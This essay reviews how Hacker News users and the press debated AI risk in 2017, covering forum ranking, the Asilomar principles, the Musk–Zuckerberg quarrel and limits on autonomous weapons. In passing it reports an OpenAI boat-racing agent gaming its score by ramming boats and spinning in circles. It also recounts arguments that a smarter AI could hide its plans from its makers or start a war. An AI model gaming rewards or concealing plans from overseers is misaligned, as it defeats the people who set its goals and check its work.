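# Hacker News on AI risk in 2017: Asilomar, Musk and Zuckerberg, autonomous weapons, Dota 2 and AlphaGo Zero

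## Hacker News in 2017 and what its record shows

Hacker News is a link-sharing forum for programmers and people who start technology companies. Y Combinator, a Californian investor in young start-ups, has run it since 2007. Users submit links, vote on them and comment. A submission together with its comments is a thread, and its vote score is its points. In 2017 six events set off arguments there about the dangers of artificial intelligence:

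- In January AI researchers and entrepreneurs met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on a list of principles for the field, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented to its readers.
- In late July Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, disagreed in public about whether AI was dangerous.
- On 11 August a program built by OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, beat a former world champion 2–0 at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, as OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* records; the main submission, "OpenAI at the Dota 2 World Championships", got 510 points.
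- On 21 August the founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.
- On 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.
- On 18 October Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a Go program that had learned without human games, which Silver and Hassabis introduced in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017); on Hacker News the link ran under the title "AlphaGo Zero: Learning from scratch".

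AI was a side interest for most of the forum's users. In the last full week of July 2017, according to hn-summary's *Top HN Stories*, the highest-scoring submission, with 1,213 points, was Adobe's notice that it would stop distributing Flash Player. The rest of the top ten included a tool for inspecting database queries, a petition about Flash and a course in computational linear algebra.

### How a submission rises and falls

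Hacker News's staff explain in their FAQ that the ranking divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it. They then list other influences, among them users' flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes "overheated discussions". Ken Shirriff worked out the details from outside. For *How Hacker News ranking really works* (Shirriff, 2013) he downloaded the top sixty stories every minute for several days and compared their order with the site's published code. The order mostly fitted this formula:

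score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The subtraction removes the submitter's own vote. Because the exponent on age is much larger than the one on votes, every story sinks. Suppose the Dota post had collected all of its 510 points within a day. At 24 hours old, its score would have been 509^0.8 ÷ 26^1.8, or about 0.42. A new post with five points after one hour scores 4^0.8 ÷ 3^1.8, which is also about 0.42. A simpler version of the formula, without the 0.8 exponent, also circulates, for instance in *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015). Under that version the new post would need eleven or twelve points to match the Dota post, so the omission makes posts with many points appear to hold their rank longer than they did.

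The penalties matter more for arguments about AI. Shirriff found that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried one. One type is automatic and aimed at quarrels. It applies once a story has at least forty comments and more comments than votes, and it multiplies the score by the ratio of votes to comments, squared in the published code and, Shirriff suspected, cubed in practice. For a post with 60 votes and 90 comments, the cubed ratio is about 0.3, which has the same effect as counting each vote as roughly a fifth of a vote. Shirriff watched an article about Chromebooks fall from fifth place to twenty-second when it received its fortieth comment.

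He also found standing penalties on whole websites, including theguardian.com, theverge.com, businessinsider.com and rt.com. If those were still in place four years later, they would have lowered the ranking of those sites' stories about remarks by Musk or Putin, which reached most people through the press. They would not have affected posts by OpenAI and DeepMind, which both published on their own sites.

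Users can also push a story down by flagging it. In 2014 edwintorok submitted *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, a blog post which claimed that the ranking buried stories on social issues. A moderator known as dang answered that the code did not take topics into account. He wrote that users flag threads that turn into flamewars, meaning "angry arguments over predictable positions", and that they flag threads about basic income and programming-language disputes as readily as those about politics. The blog post's author replied that if people flag some subjects more than others, a system that acts on flags is biased against those subjects, whatever its code contains. Another commenter admitted to flagging diversity stories as flamewar bait while also happily joining the flamewars.

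The two sides were talking about different things, and for the 2017 record the blog author's point is the one that counts. A dispute over whether AI might destroy humanity is a good candidate for more comments than votes, and for flags. A clean technical result is not. So when a controversial AI story is missing from the top of the page, one possibility is that nobody cared, and another is that people cared enough to fight about it. (Shirriff measured in 2013 and dang wrote in 2014. The settings may have moved by 2017, though the staff's FAQ describes the same general machinery.)

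### The owner's interest

Readers of the OpenAI threads should also know that Y Combinator, which owned Hacker News, had ties to OpenAI. The notes to Y Combinator's November 2017 podcast, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), list Sam Altman as president of Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI. Musk was the other co-chairman. In the podcast, Altman interviews two of the engineers behind the Dota bot and asks where people should be working "if we're trying to make it come faster", meaning AI. Y Combinator (2017) had also recommended the video of the match on its company blog three days after the match.

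Users were already suspicious of this kind of tie in 2014. In that year's thread, one user counted four stories critical of Airbnb, a company that Y Combinator had funded, that had dropped in rank despite plenty of votes and comments, and asked whether someone was protecting an investment. The staff say in the FAQ that the forum's team is editorially independent and moderates less when Y Combinator or one of its companies is the subject. This assurance comes from the forum's owner, but a little outside evidence supports it. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* includes 35 submissions of the laboratory's work for 2017, ten of which got ten points or fewer. If the forum had been steadily promoting its president's other project, those submissions would probably have done better. The list doesn't rule out a boost for a particular post, which nobody outside the company could have seen.

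### What got attention

The same list puts a year of one laboratory's output on a single scale, which allows a comparison that the other five events don't.

| OpenAI submission, 2017 | Date | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating GTA V into Universe | 11 January | 805 |
| Unsupervised sentiment neuron | 6 April | 603 |
| OpenAI at the Dota 2 World Championships | 11 August | 510 |
| More on Dota 2 | 16 August | 252 |
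| Learning from Human Preferences | 13 June | 78 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 20 July | 35 |

A post about connecting a crime video game to OpenAI's training software ranked first. Five submissions about the Dota bot received a total of 951 points. "Learning from Human Preferences" ranked seventeenth for the year, and its companion, "Gathering Human Feedback", received 4 points. "Proximal Policy Optimization" ranked twenty-third.

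"Learning from Human Preferences" showed how to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used that method to turn raw language models into ChatGPT. It did that tuning with Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn. OpenAI had earlier used the same algorithm to train five cooperating Dota agents to beat semi-professional players, as Altman wrote in *Reinforcement Learning Progress*.

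The voters can't fairly be blamed for this, because almost nobody outside the field could have picked out those two papers in the summer of 2017, and a match against a famous player is easier to enjoy than an optimisation method. They also gave 603 points to the runner-up, the "sentiment neuron", which is another reason not to judge them too harshly. It came from a network that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, but which had also learned to detect whether a review was favourable. In the podcast, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, used it as his example of what larger models might bring.

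Points also depend a good deal on luck. Someone submitted "Competitive Self-Play" twice on 11 October; one copy got 374 points and the other got 4. "Learning to Cooperate, Compete, and Communicate" got 17 points on 8 June and 199 the next day. In a comment on how the site rescues overlooked stories, the moderator dang said that software sifts the submissions, moderators and a few users look through what remains, and chance decides the timing. A gap between 510 points and 35 is probably meaningful, but one between 78 and 35 may not be.

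None of hn-summary's lists for the week of 23 July includes a story about the Musk–Zuckerberg exchange. The tenth-placed story overall had 537 points, so no submission about the exchange can have scored more than that. The tenth in the list for general news outlets had 257. One of the smaller lists that week did include a story about Kalashnikov's new autonomous weapons, with 56 points, a month before the letter to the UN.

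### A second measure

Kale Davis, who has no affiliation with Y Combinator, compiles Hacker Newsletter, a weekly email of links from the forum. In September 2017 he told readers that it had passed 50,000 subscribers (Hacker Newsletter, 2017). He chooses the links according to his own taste, so they are a useful check on the vote counts.

Davis included nothing on Musk and Zuckerberg in Hacker Newsletter's *Issue #362* (2017), sent on 28 July, though he linked to an essay on the future of deep learning and an article on how a computer solved checkers. *Issue #365* (2017), sent on 18 August, a week after the Dota match, left out the bot but linked to DeepMind's release of a research version of another game, StarCraft II. On 25 August, *Issue #366* (2017) included OpenAI's technical follow-up on the bot but not the UN letter, which was then four days old. *Issue #368* (2017), sent on 8 September,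 did not mention Putin's remark of a week earlier. It included a piece on Musk and what great communication looks like, and a Google post introducing the Transformer, the neural network design on which nearly all large language models have since been built. AlphaGo Zero appeared in the opening group of links in *Issue #374* (2017) on 20 October, two days after the announcement. The issue of 3 February was not found, so it is unknown whether it covered Asilomar.

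Of the five events that can be checked, Davis linked to the two in which somebody had built something and skipped the three in which prominent people had made statements. This is a small sample, and flags may have removed some of the statements before he saw them. Still, he wasn't avoiding the subject of dangerous AI. The issue of 25 August also includes "That Alien Message", a story from the rationalist forum LessWrong in which humanity plays the part of a superintelligence whose slow, far less capable makers believe they have contained it.

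The 20 October email that included AlphaGo Zero also listed, further down, Paperclips, a browser game by the designer Frank Lantz. The player is an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It begins by selling them one at a time and ends by converting the whole universe into them. Lantz took the premise from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine can be lethal without malice if it is highly capable and its goal leaves out everything else people value. Tens of thousands of programmers received the argument that week in the form of a game.

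### From points to opinions

A story's points don't show what people thought of it, because readers can't downvote stories on Hacker News. Someone who finds a post alarming, finds it silly or wants to come back to it later can only add a point or do nothing. Opinions appear in the comments, which researchers have tried to measure in at least one study. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,195 submissions that linked to AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 4,476 comments, from May 2022 to May 2024. Two of the researchers labelled samples of 385 stories and 385 comments by hand as positive, negative or neutral towards AI. Their agreement on the comments was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then tested four language models against the agreed labels and used the best one, GPT-4o mini, to label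 the rest. Its accuracy score on comments was 0.76 out of 1. Most reactions were neutral, and favourable ones outnumbered hostile ones throughout the two years.

It would be a mistake to assume the same of 2017. There is a five-year gap, and these are posts in which people show off software. At least 19% of the posters had worked on the project themselves. Praise for a browser extension doesn't show what the commenter thinks about human extinction. The method would also struggle with the older threads. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues kept only direct replies to the submission, which is reasonable for product feedback but would throw away most of an argument. It also isn't obvious whether to label a commenter as positive towards AI if they think it will soon be enormously powerful and are frightened by that.

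The commenters were self-selected. They read an English-language forum owned by a start-up investor, and they had the time and temper to argue. Dang worried in 2014 that angry threads drive thoughtful users away, and if he was right, the angriest threads are the least representative. He also thought the forum was split on most divisive subjects, with each side convinced that the site favoured the other, so readers should be wary of phrases like "Hacker News believed". For some of the six events, no readable copy of the thread turned up, so the arguments have to come from the pages people were linking to at the time.

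## Whether advanced AI was a danger to plan for

The Asilomar principles in January and the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg in July both raised the question of whether people should prepare now for machines that might surpass them or deal first with existing harms. No readable copy of the threads on either event turned up, but users argued the question elsewhere on Hacker News, often in threads that mentioned Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two websites have gathered those comments. HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence* has the longer exchanges, most of them undated and several clearly older than 2017. Hacker News Books has shorter comments, dated from 2014 to 2021.

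### Twenty-three principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed a long list of views on how to manage AI into a draft, which they revised after surveying the people due to attend. At the conference, small groups reworked the wording and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. A final survey measured support for every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

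Agreement on that scale was easier to reach because the text gives no estimate of the risk in dispute. Principle 21 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a billion can both sign that and act on it in completely different ways.

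Principle 19, "Capability Caution", was more contentious. Under it, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with the wording but was bothered by it. He thought it hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which would distract people from job loss and from terrorists who might program an AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a security laboratory at the University of Louisville, took the opposite view. He argued that cryptographers assume the worst case by default, and that if AI researchers do the same and turn out to be wrong, nothing is lost. That holds only if preparing for the worst case doesn't draw attention away from other problems, and Weld was concerned that it would.

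In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, refused to sign the principles. He had attended the preceding conference but was not invited to Asilomar. He pointed out that under the principles, AI should conform to human values and respect the health of society, but people's values conflict and people disagree about what a healthy society is. He argued that unless developers must disclose what their advanced systems are for and how they work, the public can only trust "technology elites" to settle these ambiguities well.

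Hibbard also argued that governments could enforce the rules by looking for undeclared projects much as they look for nuclear weapons programmes, because advanced AI uses many processors and a lot of electricity. To those who feared that openness would help criminals, he replied that respectable firms need watching too, since Volkswagen had hidden its emissions cheating in secret software.

Critics were still making a version of his complaint years later. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, counted the principles among the "industry-driven" attempts to deal with AI's risks and used the history of biotechnology to show their limits. California legislators recited all 23 principles in a 2023 resolution, whose text is on LegiScan, but such a resolution does not bind companies.

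### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

Musk wanted government regulation. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He said that AI, unlike car accidents, plane crashes or faulty drugs, threatened civilisation as a whole, and that a government that waited to react would be too late. He also argued that no company could slow down alone, because its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster, so a regulator would have to tell every team to pause. As an example of the danger, he imagined an AI that used hacking and fake news to start a war and drive up the value of defence investments. He added that he was against overregulation. Three weeks later, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec,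 2017) reported a much milder request.

Zuckerberg gave his view in a live video on Sunday 23 July. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). Musk tweeted on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) covers both the video and Musk's reply.

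The World Economic Forum (2017) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. His argument implies that delaying AI would also harm people, and those people are easier to count than the victims of a superintelligence. Musk accepted this point about his own products. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes him scolding journalists on a Tesla earnings call for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent.

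In a comment of 16 October 2017, which Hacker News Books preserves, the Hacker News user TeMPOraL saw no contradiction in Musk attacking advanced AI that did not exist yet while being "huge on self-driving". A pause on the most advanced systems would lead to few additional road deaths if regulators can separate them from self-driving, but Zuckerberg's objection stands if both depend on the same research. The two overlapped a good deal in 2017, since most of the progress in both came from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

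### Starting before the danger is visible

One of the more practical arguments for starting early came from the history of email. A commenter in HN Books' collection recalled that nobody had worried that SMTP, the protocol that carries email, let people send millions of unwanted messages at almost no cost. Early on, the designers could have made each sender's computer do a little work per message. By the time spam was a problem, it was too late to change the protocol, and everyone has had to make do with filters. The commenter wanted more foresight about driverless cars, facial recognition and algorithms in the courts, and did not much care whether AGI ever arrived. This is a good argument for foresight in general but a weaker one for work on superintelligence, because the designers of email had an existing protocol to examine.

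The sceptics' point was roughly that it was too early to plan for advanced AI. "We don't really need to start writing traffic rules for flying cars," one of them wrote. Another user answered that people were having exactly that discussion about drones. That was true, but drones already existed by then. Both sides were guessing how far off AGI was.

Believers had a reply to the charge that AGI was as fanciful as a warp drive. Human brains exist, ggreer wrote in March 2015, so human-level intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that brains are the best possible design. Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017), published within a week of Musk's tweet, added an argument about speed from the neuroscientist Sam Harris. It said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than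 a person could make 20,000 years of human progress in a week. The arithmetic is about right (a million weeks is about 19,000 years), but it only covers thinking, and faster thinking would not make a drug trial run any faster.

One user thought people would be able to understand something smarter than themselves. The user argued that no single engineer understands the whole of a Boeing 787, yet groups of people build and fly them safely, and that anyone who studies Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, can understand how it works. Another commenter replied that an airliner doesn't compete with its engineers, and that a group of people with IQs of 70 would struggle to predict a rival with an IQ of 210 who had good reason to hide her plans. The same commenter also imagined machines with a thousand times human IQ, which means very little because IQ scores only rank people against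 each other, but the argument about concealment doesn't depend on those numbers.

Other users thought all this was a distraction. One was "incredibly disappointed in the current AI risk movement" because it worried about rogue machines while wealth concentrated, surveillance spread and jobs disappeared. He suggested that people who wanted an unlikely catastrophe to worry about should consider bioweapons, which he said already work and are about as dangerous. In an April 2015 comment collected on Hacker News Books, chubot, who had read Bostrom's book on Musk's recommendation, predicted that special-purpose AI would collect everyone's data and shape their behaviour. The comment added that one could easily imagine "a company like Facebook or Google deciding to sway an election".

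Three years later, Metz recounts, Zuckerberg spent two days answering questions from Congress about data privacy and Facebook's part in spreading misinformation before the 2016 election. Chubot was right about the company and the kind of harm, but the charge was that Facebook had let misinformation spread, which didn't require showing that it had decided to sway the vote.

The usual reply to the charge of distraction was that the near and distant problems run on different timescales and both deserve clever people's time. That is a fair point, but neither side gave figures for how much money or talent each problem was getting, so it is hard to say whether one was drawing them away from the other.

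Users also disagreed about what the paperclip story proved. One user in HN Books' collection objected that it shows only the danger of giving a machine a single goal, and that a sensible designer would also tell it to spare the ecosystem or to make no more than 100 million paperclips. Another had argued that the story stands for failures that designers do not foresee, and a list of precautions covers only the ones they do. By 2018 Metz could point to a small real case. OpenAI had trained a system to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The system had a single goal, so the case could also support the first user's objection, but the result surprised the experts who set that goal.

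### Who was qualified to judge

AI researchers questioned Musk's expertise, as he had questioned Zuckerberg's in his tweet. Vanian quotes Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complaining that he and others had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers" without success. The Irish Times (2017) quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, who wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom. It also quoted his remark that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. Large language models have since shown that this literature was a poor guide to what was coming.

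Hacker News users argued over the same point in a related thread that was not about any of the six events. They were discussing an essay on whether "tool" AIs, which only supply answers, would lose out to "agent" AIs, which act for themselves. The surviving copy is undated, but the thread is probably from around 2016, because one commenter calls Bostrom's neuroscience degree twenty years old and compares it to a programming course taken in 1996.

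In that thread a user compared the study of AI to alchemy. The user argued that even Isaac Newton got nowhere with chemistry because the tools of his day were too crude, and that nobody yet understood minds well enough to ask sensible questions about AI. Maciej Cegłowski had used the comparison in his sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words). In a December 2016 post included in Hacker News Books, a commenter called mundo thought it a fair and rather important criticism of Bostrom.

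Others replied that there were already sensible questions and some answers. Reinforcement learning had proven results, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had mathematically defined an ideal learning agent, AIXI. The sceptics said that AIXI cannot run on any real computer, so theorems about it do not apply to any machine that somebody could build. A defender answered that even a finite version of AIXI does not represent itself as part of the world it acts in, so it can't look after its own survival, and that weaker imitations would share the flaw.

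That question about AI is precise and has an answer, which the alchemy comparison had ruled out. The answer is still a long way from showing that any real machine would be dangerous. But the comparison's larger weakness was that people can build things they don't understand. According to Metz, Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that many of the AI systems Facebook was using made decisions in ways people didn't really understand.

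The thread then turned to Bostrom's qualifications. One user said that he and his allies had about as much training as science fiction writers. Another pointed out that he had a master's degree in computational neuroscience. Someone replied that the degree came from a one-year course two decades earlier. The second user listed four books and more than thirty journal articles by Bostrom and asked people to argue with his ideas instead of the man.

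A defender of Bostrom in HN Books' collection had a better answer than a list of degrees. He guessed that Bostrom probably couldn't say which activation function to use in a neural network, but thought this didn't matter because Bostrom was reasoning about what happens when a system pursues a goal more effectively than people do, and that reasoning stays the same whichever technique engineers use. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* made a similar argument against Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had surveyed AI researchers to try to show that Bostrom was wrong. The article argued that a survey of opinions doesn't address the argument that made Bostrom's book influential.

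Experience in building AI systems should count for more on timing, but even there the builders' record was mixed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and had tried to talk Musk out of his fears in 2014, said that a machine able to beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist. Metz notes that DeepMind revealed such a machine two weeks later.

The researchers were also less united than the critics claimed. In 2018 Etzioni said that those on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". But at Asilomar, when the chair of a nine-person panel asked whether superintelligence was possible, everyone said yes except Musk, who said no as a joke. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme and wanted to prepare while things were still quiet.

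### Whether motive mattered

Musk and Zuckerberg both had a financial interest in AI. Tesla needed it for self-driving, and Facebook needed it to choose what people saw. A few weeks after the 2014 dinner, according to Metz, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's cars. That interest gave people a reason to doubt Musk. In October 2017, TeMPOraL replied to someone who had written "No wonder Musk tries to demonize AI", saying it was more likely that Bostrom had convinced him. The dates are consistent with that explanation, since Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, in a tweet that also called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

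Quillette went further, arguing that even if Musk were only promoting himself, that would show something disappointing about him and nothing about AI. This reasoning works for an argument that anyone can check, but less well for testimony, which was part of what Musk gave the governors. He told them that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. Listeners who couldn't see what he had seen had good reason to ask what he stood to gain, and Zuckerberg's optimism about technology that his own company used deserved the same scrutiny. Motive matters even more for the Asilomar principles, because in practice a company that makes a vague promise gets to decide what it means.

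### Whether rules could come first

Not everyone who worried about AI supported regulating it. One user in HN Books' collection found the long-term arguments persuasive but thought that hasty rules would do more harm than good at that stage. A sceptic argued that nobody can make policy for a machine that nobody has the slightest idea how to build. He was particularly annoyed by calls for legislation, including one from Altman, whose company owned the forum.

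Another user compared AGI to the software in aircraft and missile silos. Engineers work out what that software must do, try to prove that it does it, and test it thoroughly before release, because a failure could kill people. The user asked why AGI should be treated more casually than an autopilot. A reply on the sceptic's side said that a runaway machine would give plenty of warning and time to pull the plug. The user who made the comparison said this missed the point, because a badly made machine in an important job can do great damage without running away. That argument is strong because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. But it does depend on someone knowing what the machine is for, which is obvious for an autopilot and may be less clear for AGI.

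Musk's point about competition came up in the thread on tool and agent AIs. One user wrote that if caution slows a laboratory down by a tenth, the winners will be those that ignored it. He thought this argument had some merit but said people treat the outcome as inevitable, when laws and programmers' consciences could push the other way. By September 2017 Etzioni, one of Musk's sharpest critics, was also discussing rules, for harms that people could already describe. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017) dismissed Musk's talk of an existential threat as science fiction but granted that AI's effects on weapons, jobs and privacy were valid concerns.

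### What the companies and legislators did next

Both men went on to build the kind of system they had argued about. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and wrote in a public letter that July that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 principles said that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, but its 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

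In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, although by then he ran a company that made them. Fortune (2024) reported that LeCun opposed the bill and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it. The governor vetoed it, but in 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and other states have followed, and the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Legislators have therefore acted before any catastrophe of the kind Musk described, but only once there were products to regulate, much as the sceptic on Hacker News would have expected. None of these laws requires all the companies to pause together, which is what Musk had asked the governors for.

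## Whether limits on military AI could hold

A government can order every company in its territory to stop, but nobody can give that order to armies. The letter to the UN in August 2017 and Putin's remark eleven days later raised the question of whether countries could agree to limit military AI and keep to the agreement.

No readable copy of the Hacker News threads on either event was found, nor any record of their titles or points, so the arguments here come from the letter, the press and campaigners. The closest surviving comment is from the thread on tool and agent AIs, where a user questioned whether cautious laboratories were bound to lose to reckless ones. The dispute over military AI is mostly about whether the same is true of armies.

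### What the founders signed

The letter was addressed to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons countries consider inhumane or indiscriminate. In December 2016 the members had agreed to set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the group was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, but the meeting was cancelled for lack of money. The organisers presented the letter that same day at the opening of an AI conference in Melbourne, when it was still Sunday evening in America. The Future of Life Institute (2017) counted 116 signers from 26 countries, all founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, also named Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

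In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others could turn their technologies into weapons. They welcomed the expert group, offered it technical advice and asked its members to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race". They ended by imploring the countries to find a way to protect everyone from the dangers. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also reported this request. The founders did not draft a treaty or propose a specific rule.

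Most readers thought the 2017 letter called for an outright ban. James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017) preserves the Guardian's headline. Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called such headlines misleading because the letter doesn't explicitly call for a ban, and The Cipher Brief made the same complaint. The headlines were understandable, though, because Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, noted that the letter was more cautious than its own press release, which said the group wanted "a ban on their use internationally". An earlier letter, from July 2015, did urge a ban, and more than 20,000 people had signed it.

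The organisers wanted a ban, but the founders signed a vaguer letter that left room for weaker measures, such as limits on exports or a rule that a person must approve each target. The objection that "a ban would never work" therefore applies to the press release rather than the letter.

### A lesson for schoolchildren and a reply on Twitter

Putin spoke on 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year, in an open science lesson for schoolchildren. The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* notes that he also talked about space, medicine and the human brain. He said AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Most outlets put that line in their headlines, as Meyer (2017) did in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in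 Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.

The rest of Putin's remarks got less attention. SBS News carried an agency report in which he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender.

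Musk replied on 4 September with a link to the story and the words "It begins …". In a later tweet, which Afflictor reprinted, he wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He added that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that striking first gave it the best chance of winning.

Seven weeks earlier Musk had told the US governors that a regulator should make every company pause. But no regulator has authority over Russia, China and the United States, so this would not address the danger he was now describing, a third world war. Anyone who agreed with him about that danger needed a different answer, and the obvious candidate was a treaty.

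### Why a treaty might fail

Simonite thought a ban was impractical. Human Rights Watch (2017) supported one but acknowledged doubts about whether countries could agree on a treaty or make it work. The case against limits starts with the technology, which is cheap and has civilian uses. The founders themselves conceded that their products could be repurposed. Farmers and film crews use small drones, and software that recognises a pedestrian for a driverless car can also recognise a soldier. Autonomous drones need nothing as rare as the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, which few countries can make, so governments can't control them by controlling their ingredients.

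Cheating is therefore hard to detect. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft running different software. A peacetime inspector learns little about what the drone will do in a war, because its owner can load another program in minutes. Even the wreckage after an attack may not show who or what chose the target. Hibbard, the critic of the Asilomar principles, had hoped that governments could find secret AI projects by their processors and electricity use. That might work for a giant data centre, but a targeting program can run on a small chip.

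A country that doesn't build autonomous weapons may lose to one that does. Jamming the radio link to a remotely piloted drone usually defeats it, but a drone that picks its own targets keeps flying, and it reacts faster than a person can. A general who suspects the other side of cheating on an agreement therefore has a reason to cheat too, and the other side can foresee this.

The argument fits into one inequality. Cheating pays when

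G > p × C

where G is the military gain from cheating, p the chance of getting caught and C the cost of getting caught. If the chance is one in ten, the cost has to be more than ten times the gain before an untrustworthy government will behave. Software makes p small and jamming makes G large.

Some supporters of limits accepted much of this. Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World* discussed a 2018 pledge by more than 160 organisations and 2,460 individuals not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. The signers wrote that one group acting alone could too easily spark an arms race that the world lacked the technical tools to manage.

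### Why it might work anyway

The usual reply to doubts that limits could hold is that countries have already banned weapons that were cheap, easy to hide and tempting. Morris mentioned the treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and someone IEEE Spectrum interviewed wanted a similar ban.

The ban on chemical weapons is harder for the sceptics to explain. The ingredients are cheap and many have ordinary industrial uses, yet almost every country has joined the 1993 convention against these weapons. Some members have cheated. In April 2017, four months before the founders' letter, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government, which had joined the convention in 2013. But other armies did not respond by rebuilding their own stocks of gas, as we would expect if one violation were enough to restart the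 arms race.

The ban on blinding lasers addresses the point about civilian uses, because it shows that a treaty can forbid one use of a technology without forbidding the technology itself. Countries adopted the ban in 1995, before such weapons had become common, as a protocol to the same convention that the founders were writing to. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not those that measure distances or guide bombs.

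However, the bans on gas and blinding lasers don't show that armies would give up a weapon that gave them a large advantage. Gas drifts with the wind and troops can wear masks, and a laser that blinds a soldier does little that a bullet doesn't. Armies could manage without these weapons, but it isn't clear that they could manage without autonomous ones once their enemies had learned to jam remotely controlled ones. Whether limits could hold seems to depend mainly on this, which is partly an empirical question about how much better a drone fights when nobody is steering it.

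Stigma can also help a limit hold by making the consequences of getting caught worse. It needs no inspectors, because engineers can refuse to do the work and foreign customers can refuse to buy. The 2018 pledge was an attempt to create that kind of pressure. One fair objection is that stigma most affects governments that care about their reputation, so it might disarm the scrupulous ones first. The history of poison gas suggests that scrupulous armies can accept that disadvantage when the weapon isn't decisive.

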